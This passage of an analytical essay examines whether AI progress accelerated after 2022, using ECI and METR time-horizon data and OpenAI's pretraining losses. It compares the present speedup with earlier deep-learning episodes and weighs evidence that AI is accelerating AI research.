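Researchers also reused specific inventions across fields. Residual connections from the 2015 ImageNet winner helped IBM's speech recognizer, AlphaGo Zero and Google's translation system. Training compute is hardly a separate case, since it is an input to the other six.

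The fast phases in the table lasted about 4, 6, 5, 2, 0.3, 3 and 5 years, with an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 2.0. If the cases were independent, the standard error of the average would be 2.0/√7, or 0.75 years, and the 95 percent range for the true average would be 1.8 to 5.5 years.

Now suppose that the length of a fast phase depends partly on its underlying cause and partly on the particular field. Let σ² be the variance of a single case and ρ the share of it that comes from the cause. Averaging seven fields divides the field's part by seven, but it does not reduce the cause's part, which is the same in every case. The variance of the average is therefore

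σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/7).

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the mean is 0.57σ², the same as for 1.75 independent cases. The spread of the seven lengths also understates σ, because a cause they all share adds nothing to the differences between them. Their spread reflects only half of the variance, so σ is 2.0 × √2, or 2.8 years, and the standard error rises from 0.75 to 2.1 years.

| Share of variance from the common cause (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent cases | 95% range for the average length |
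|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.8–5.5 years |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.3–7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0–8.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0–12.2 years |

Nobody has measured ρ, and the ranges assume a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero. They also don't account for the bias from choosing dramatic cases, which adding more such cases would not remove.

The wider ranges apply to AI speedups of any cause. For further speedups driven by deep learning, the common part would stay the same, so the right range for their average length would be 1.8 to 5.5 years. The 95 percent range for the length of a single new episode would run from almost nothing to nearly nine years, because the seven differ so much.

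## The measured acceleration since 2022

Most of the evidence that AI progress has sped up since 2022 comes from two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Progress on both sped up during 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The ECI has since risen about twice as fast as before. Results from autumn 2026 suggest a second speedup, but it is too early to rule out a one-off jump.

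### How the ECI works

Single benchmarks now saturate too quickly to show four years of progress. The ECI gets around this with a method from school testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The method assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A program searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Models tested on both an old test and a harder new one link the two, so the scale can extend past the ceiling of any single test. Epoch AI sets the units by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

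On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 140 gets 50 percent of the items right, one with 150 gets 73 percent, and one with 160 gets 88 percent. Each ten-point increase in ECI multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7. If the best ECI rises by 6 points a year, the best score on this benchmark takes 3.3 years to go from 50 to 88 percent. At 14 points a year, it takes 1.4 years.

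As with Elo ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful. Calling one period "twice as fast" as another assumes that ten points represent the same gain at 120 as at 160, and whether they do depends on the formula.

### How the time horizon works

METR starts by estimating how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing people who do it. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

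probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, a model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

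*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes the original set of 170 tasks, which includes 66 small software tasks, research engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours, and a varied group of tasks from security, machine learning and general reasoning.

Analysts plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time and a steeper line means a shorter one. A horizon that grew by one hour every year would appear as a flattening curve on this scale.

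### The speedup of 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the 17 models that had set ECI records since December 2021.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6–11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13–18 |
| Speedup | 1.85-fold | 1.3- to 3.1-fold |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023–August 2024 |

The two lines fit better than a single line by 3.4 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which counts as positive but not strong evidence of a break. Because the two lines have to meet, they also cannot show a jump.

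METR's time horizons also began growing faster, but estimates of how much vary. Epoch AI's method showed growth 40 percent faster from October 2024. METR's first report estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. It said the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months since 2024, but based this on only six data points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

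One model can change such estimates a great deal. In the data Epoch AI used, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, doubling every 8.5 months. It then reached 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 4.3 months. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so the doubling time for the later period could be from 2.8 to 6.7 months.

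In April 2026, Epoch AI ran its eight-curve prediction test on four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The eight candidates were a single line, a line that could bend, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and five curves that steepen over time. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

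The two separate lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is stronger evidence of an acceleration than of any particular shape. Epoch AI chose the split knowing when reasoning models had appeared, which gave the two-line fit an advantage.

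A single line fitted the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in training.

### How much of the gain was a jump

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate of progress at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. This 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the rate for other models.

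By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, a lead of nearly three years. A quarter of that lead comes from the jump and the rest from the faster trend.

The old rate is less certain. Among models without reasoning, the record barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points in a year. The figure of 6 points a year is therefore an average of a flat year and a fast one. Part of the speedup may have begun before the first reasoning models, which would fit the April 2024 break in the December study. Epoch AI notes that the reasoning label does not isolate a single change, because over the same few months developers also began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The flat year may also be partly a measurement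 error, because GPT-4's score could be between 121 and 130.

### The records of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set an ECI record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

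The September trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that interval, about five months ahead of the line. The table gives the average rate between selected records.

| From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15 |
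| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 27 |

Up to June 2026, the records fit one steady trend. The evidence for a second speedup on the ECI comes from the last five months, and a period that ends with a surprising record will always look fast. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as new results come in, which has moved some scores by about a point.

### Anthropic's separate speedup

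The pace of progress at one company can change even when the overall pace stays the same. In November 2026, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3- to 3-fold. Outsiders cannot fully check the wider conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

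The public scores show a similar change. The best Anthropic models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 24 a year from then until Fable 5.2.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the same speedup reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this account, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, and the overall record does not show two separate speedups. Epoch AI's scores partly support this, since they show no clear break for Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic's models gained about 12 points a year in the eight months before October 2024 and 13.5 a year in the eleven months after.

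The second half is harder to defend after November. Catching up can explain why Anthropic improved faster than OpenAI for a while, but not why Anthropic's newest model is well above the trend for the whole field. If Anthropic keeps both its pace and its lead, the overall record will improve faster too.

Part of Anthropic's gain may also be a jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit well with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued in its assessment against a jump alone.

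### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another metric, pretraining loss, changed much more sharply in 2026. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it to reason or act as an assistant. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each small piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

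In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). All 13 were tested on code from OpenAI's own collection. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to these results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct continuation grew by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and 17 percent a year afterward.

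In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers a simpler explanation than a lasting acceleration. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a model released around March 2026 combined the research that had built up in the meantime. The company could then quickly use computing power it had been unable to use well before.

Two years at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, while nine months at the new rate lower it by about 0.12. A backlog can therefore explain the break only if the failed attempts had held the old rate far below what OpenAI would normally have achieved. OpenAI's record alone isn't enough to tell whether they did. Loss curves from other companies would help, and Anthropic published its own in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

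Loss also doesn't reflect the training that produced much of the 2024 speedup. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So a faster fall in loss need not produce an equally large change in the ECI.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers wrote on December 5 that the loss data break from their trend, while the ECI and METR's own capability index do not. Their hypothesis is that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The evidence to date fits a single faster trend in measured capability since 2024. There may be a second speedup, but so far it has appeared clearly only in OpenAI's pretraining and Anthropic's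 models.

### Whether the speedup is general

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's April test mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in these fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning on them at large scale. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR added tasks that are harder to check in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable on such tasks than on easily checked ones, but a single round of tests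 cannot show how fast they are improving.

The ECI and the time horizon may also share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Both test many of the same models on tasks that developers have reason to train for, and reasoning models use more computation per answer. If models improved faster on tests than at real work, both measures would speed up together.

There is evidence of such a gap. METR's *Notes* report that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular programming benchmark's tests. But the gap would create a false acceleration only if it had grown since 2024, and this result comes from one point in time. In mathematics, solutions to famous open problems such as Navier–Stokes show that the gains extend well beyond benchmarks.

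One weakness of the time horizon is that it relies partly on estimates of how long tasks take humans. In a January 2026 revision of its task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

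The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, though an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are. The published data are not enough to check whether this happened.

### The S-curve forecast

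In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. Such a curve rises exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off. They put the midpoint at June 6, 2025.

The result depends partly on the scale used for the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes, so the few most recent models have nearly all the influence on the curve. Their S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but they caution that the two methods minimize different errors and that neither was tested on new data.

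The simple S-curve soon failed. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at the midpoint, so the best horizon in June 2025, about 100 minutes, implied a maximum of about 200 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is far above the implied maximum, even allowing for the estimate's wide uncertainty and METR's revised task set. It was also ahead of the old exponential trend, which projected a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

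Ge and colleagues' main model is harder to reject. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the added effect of reasoning:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

A product of S-curves with staggered midpoints can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology takes over as the previous one levels off. Growth ends when no new technology arrives. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

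This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off. Since then, METR's November update has shown continued exponential growth, and the ECI record has risen by more than 11 points. Neither shows a plateau, which counts against the forecast, though only about five months have passed. The model also allows for another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, so continued growth cannot refute the general idea. The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative for others to compare with later data.

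### Jump or trend, then and now

The table shows how long it took in each earlier case to tell whether the first surprising gain was a jump, a burst or the start of a faster trend. The dates come from the records in the earlier sections, and with more complete records the answer might have been clear sooner.

| Case | First surprising gain | Result that could answer the question | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
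| Image classification | 2012 contest | 2014 contest | 2 years |
| Speech recognition | 2011 | 2015 record | Up to 4 years |
| Face recognition | Between 2013 and 2018 | None in the original test | Never answered |
| Go | October 2015 | AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 15 months |
| Image generation | September 2018 | Diffusion models, May 2021 | 2.7 years |
| Reading tests | BERT, October 2018 | XLNet, June 2019 | 8 months |
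| Training compute | About 2012 | OpenAI's count, 2018 | About 6 years |

The nature of a speedup became clear soonest where comparable results came out often. On the ECI, reasoning models set 13 records in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, enough to show that the 2024 speedup on this index was a small jump followed by a faster trend that has lasted about two years.

The possible second speedup is much more recent. The break in OpenAI's loss came in February 2026, and the ECI rose above its trend line only in the autumn. If the November record was a lucky result and progress returns to the September trend line, the best ECI in May 2027 should be about 175. If the November record was a real jump and progress continues from there at the same 14 points a year, it should be about 181. If the ECI keeps rising at the pace of the last five months, it should be about 188.

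## How the present speedup resembles that of 2012–2016 and how it differs

It will be months before new ECI records show whether a second speedup is under way. Until then, comparing the causes of the two periods is another way to judge how long the present pace may last.

### One new method, adopted quickly

In both periods, a single training method spread through the field within a year or two. Most ImageNet teams had copied AlexNet's approach by the 2013 contest. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic each had one within about six months. Epoch AI credits reasoning models with the acceleration on three of its four measures.

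Developers can adopt a method only once, so this resemblance suggests that the speedup will eventually fade, though not necessarily soon. ImageNet's largest yearly gains came two and three years after AlexNet, because researchers kept finding improvements such as residual connections. Reasoning models reached the two-year mark in autumn 2026. But no similar run of improvements followed the 2018 burst in image generation, which came mainly from larger batches and networks.

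### Reinforcement learning started small

Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which in 2024 used only a small share of training compute. Developers could therefore increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than total training compute. In a hypothetical example, total compute grows fivefold a year, about the current pace for frontier language models.

| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth |
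|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50-fold |
| 2 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 25-fold |
| 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 5-fold |

Once reinforcement learning's share of the compute budget stops rising, the compute spent on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Slack in compute before 2018 may have allowed a similar period of catch-up growth.

In early 2026, some forecasters on LessWrong used this argument to predict that the doubling time of METR's time horizons would return from about 3.5 months to the older seven months during 2026 or 2027. The gains already made would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about 11 times as long as on the old trend, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

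This view had some support at the time. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks it completes half the time, but on or slightly below it for tasks it completes 80 percent of the time.

Results since then do not show the slowdown. METR's November update showed continued exponential growth, and the ECI record rose faster between June and November than before. The forecasters allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so their prediction could still come true. They may also be right about reinforcement learning but wrong about overall progress, if improvements in pretraining made up the difference. The sharp break in OpenAI's pretraining loss fits that explanation. The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning would be a direct check, but companies rarely publish it.

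The catch-up argument still makes a slowdown likelier, though less so than it did at the start of 2026.

### One model for many tasks

AlexNet could only sort photographs into 1,000 classes. AlphaGo played only Go, and DeepMind trained a separate copy of DQN for each Atari game. A single current model can do many kinds of work. For example, the Gemini model that did best of the machines in the 2025 translation contest also writes programs.

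General-purpose models should help a speedup last, because a developer whose model has little room left to improve at one skill can work on another without starting again. However, deep learning was already a general method in 2012–2016, even though each trained system was narrow, so the two periods differ less than a comparison of individual systems suggests.

Recent gains are also uneven. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced researchers at choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time, even though the study kept only judgments they felt strongly about.

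The generality of today's models also has a disadvantage. If the methods behind them stopped producing gains, progress could slow on many tasks at once. From 2015 to 2017, by contrast, Go programs improved faster than ever even as progress on ImageNet slowed.

### Scales without a fixed top

The ECI and the time horizon have no ceiling, unlike the earlier recognition and reading tests, so they can measure progress for longer. The lack of a ceiling does not help progress continue, and Elo ratings and Atari scores had no ceiling either.

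A scale with no upper limit still needs hard enough tasks. Todd estimated from Anthropic's scores that Claude Mythos had a time horizon of around 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set took a person 30 hours. Researchers can add longer tasks, but timing skilled people on them is slow and expensive.

Some people expect horizons to grow faster and faster, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on Todd's post disagreed, arguing that junior programmers who can finish a task that takes several weeks are not automatically ready to lead a large, year-long project, so longer tasks may need skills that shorter ones do not.

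One way to address the shortage of hard tasks is to use unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses a benchmark of open research problems in mathematics. Such a test has no answer key to leak, but its score can jump irregularly when a model solves a famous problem.

### Much more money

AlphaGo Zero earned little directly, but leading developers now have rapidly growing sales. Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers therefore pay for part of the next round of training, and investors have a reason to fund the rest.

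Developers also have less room to increase spending than they did in 2017, when one could multiply the cost of the largest training run by 100 and still pay for it from an ordinary research budget. By one estimate, a single data centre campus that draws five gigawatts would cost about $200 billion, so another hundredfold increase is hard to imagine. A shortage of chips may limit developers before a shortage of money does. The rental price of AI chips had been falling by about 30 percent a year, but it rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026.

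Money therefore makes the current pace easier to sustain for the next few years but makes a slowdown more likely after that, unless AI's earnings keep growing with its costs. The driverless car industry also shows that money does not guarantee results on time.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The largest difference is that AI systems now help improve AI by writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. An image classifier from 2013 could not help design its successor. Google used automated searches to design networks from 2016 on, but the search program could only try combinations within a range of designs that people had set.

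The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The table gives METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks since October 2025 than in the 19 months before.

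| Basis of the estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, main analysis | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1- to 2.9-fold |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4-fold |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2-fold; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The main estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, and Mowshowitz thinks these models make a one-off jump at Mythos harder to believe. The finding surprised some close observers, including Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

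METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This counts against one explanation Todd favoured in the spring, an unusually large training run. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

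### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' output. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total. If compute had contributed less, the factor is smaller. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
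2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the amount of computing power for experiments does not change, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers must then do four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, perhaps to about ten times.

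Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models, close to Cotra's result. The third step also explains why the speedup may not last. The number of human staff is still growing at about the old rate while ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution must keep increasing to maintain the new pace of progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to treating the computing power for experiments as fixed. A company whose researchers can test many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

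software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

With computing power unchanged, the company needs 5.3 times the labour to make progress 2.5 times as fast. If it also triples its computing power for experiments, it needs only 2.2 times the labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra computing power is counted. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this, because experiments use separate computing power from the final training run. If Tadepalli is right, the pace of progress depends more on the supply of chips and is easier to interrupt.

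### Surveys, lines of code and a speed contest

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a median productivity gain of 2-fold with Opus 4.6, and that a later survey gave an average of 4-fold with Mythos. Greenblatt estimated the true gain with Mythos at about 1.6-fold, which would speed up overall progress by about 1.2-fold. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from just before the Mythos announcement, also gives 1.6-fold for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year.

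Surveys are weak evidence of the present speedup. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Counts of lines of code are also weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued from the same figure that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

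A test with a measurable result was less favourable to AI. In July 2026 METR ran AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Each further 1 percent improvement takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and compared their gains with what people could achieve for the same money. The best agents did better than people only on budgets up to about $3,000, and two older models made no real improvement. The agents worked alone, so researchers working with AI may have gained more. The test also predates the strongest models of autumn 2026.

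### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models decide which experiments to run, a skill that coding benchmarks leave out. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it on one graphics chip, and the model uses the result to choose the next experiment. The model has up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and their best attempt at each task set the human standard.

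The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

Relative to the experts' results, the quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend. Both findings can be true because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model only slightly better than the expert may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The three-month doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how quickly research results are improving.

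TasteVal's tasks are also easier to check than much of the work at leading companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models did not have to choose which problem was worth solving.

The AI systems also did not invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 final submissions, and none contained a major component that was missing from the published literature. The fast pace on ImageNet, by contrast, depended on new inventions. However, the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a new method, so the test does not show that people are better at inventing methods.

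On balance, AI's help with research is the strongest reason to expect the present speedup to last longer than the earlier ones. There is fairly good evidence that it has already sped up progress at one company, but only weak evidence that it has done so across the field.

### Tests that developers can train for

ImageNet's organizers kept the test labels secret, and NIST kept both the labels and the photographs secret. Many tests of language models, however, are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the training text. Developers also train models on tasks much like those in the tests, so scores can rise faster than the models' usefulness.

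Outsiders usually cannot tell how much this matters. METR could not establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on NanoGPT. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's description of the training data for its Claude 4 models as a "proprietary mix" of web pages, purchased material, users' conversations and text generated at Anthropic. This description is too general for outsiders to check whether the data included any particular test.

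Tuning models to benchmarks may also explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models, since Anthropic may do this less than its competitors. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gain.

Training for tests cannot explain the whole speedup. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them unpublished, yet the compute multiplier rose sharply. Models have also solved open problems in mathematics, which had no existing answers to train on. Still, some of the measured gain may disappear when researchers switch to new tests, as it did for systems that relied on shortcuts in the reading tests.

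Developers also now publish less about their methods. AlexNet's creators described their network in enough detail for others to copy it within a year. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Face recognition vendors kept their methods secret too, but NIST also kept its tests hidden. Language model developers often keep both their methods and their training data secret, while many of the tests are public. Secrecy among developers may stretch the speedup over more years, because each company has to rediscover what its competitors know.

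### The dispute over the old cases

The current disagreement is mostly about whether earlier rates of progress still apply, and less about ImageNet or Go themselves. The forecasters who expected growth in horizons to slow treat reinforcement learning as a one-time gain on top of a longer trend. On this view, the older cases are a good guide because fast growth from a small base ends when the base is no longer small. Todd likewise thought in the spring that Mythos was most likely the result of chance, catching up or an unusually large training run, and that AI's help was still too small to explain it.

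A commenter in *Why you think Anthropic has low odds of succeeding?* is more confident that automated researchers will make models cheaper to run than that they will lengthen the models' time horizons. Something similar happened on ImageNet, where the cost of reaching a given accuracy kept falling after accuracy gains slowed.

Cotra holds that past rates of progress are a poor guide once AI speeds up its own development. Better models make researchers faster, and faster research produces better models, so the gains compound. Cotra says that extrapolating this naively leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz gives a similar timescale for fully self-improving AI but adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models of July 2026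 had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

None of the seven earlier episodes included a feedback loop this strong, so they cannot show how much one would speed up progress. They are more useful for understanding the parts of the speedup that come from a new method, a larger budget or catching up. If the gains come mostly from those sources, Anthropic's pace should fall back in 2027 as the share of its computing power used for reinforcement learning and experiments stops growing. If AI's own contribution is compounding, the pace should keep rising that year even when the company's computing power grows no faster than before.
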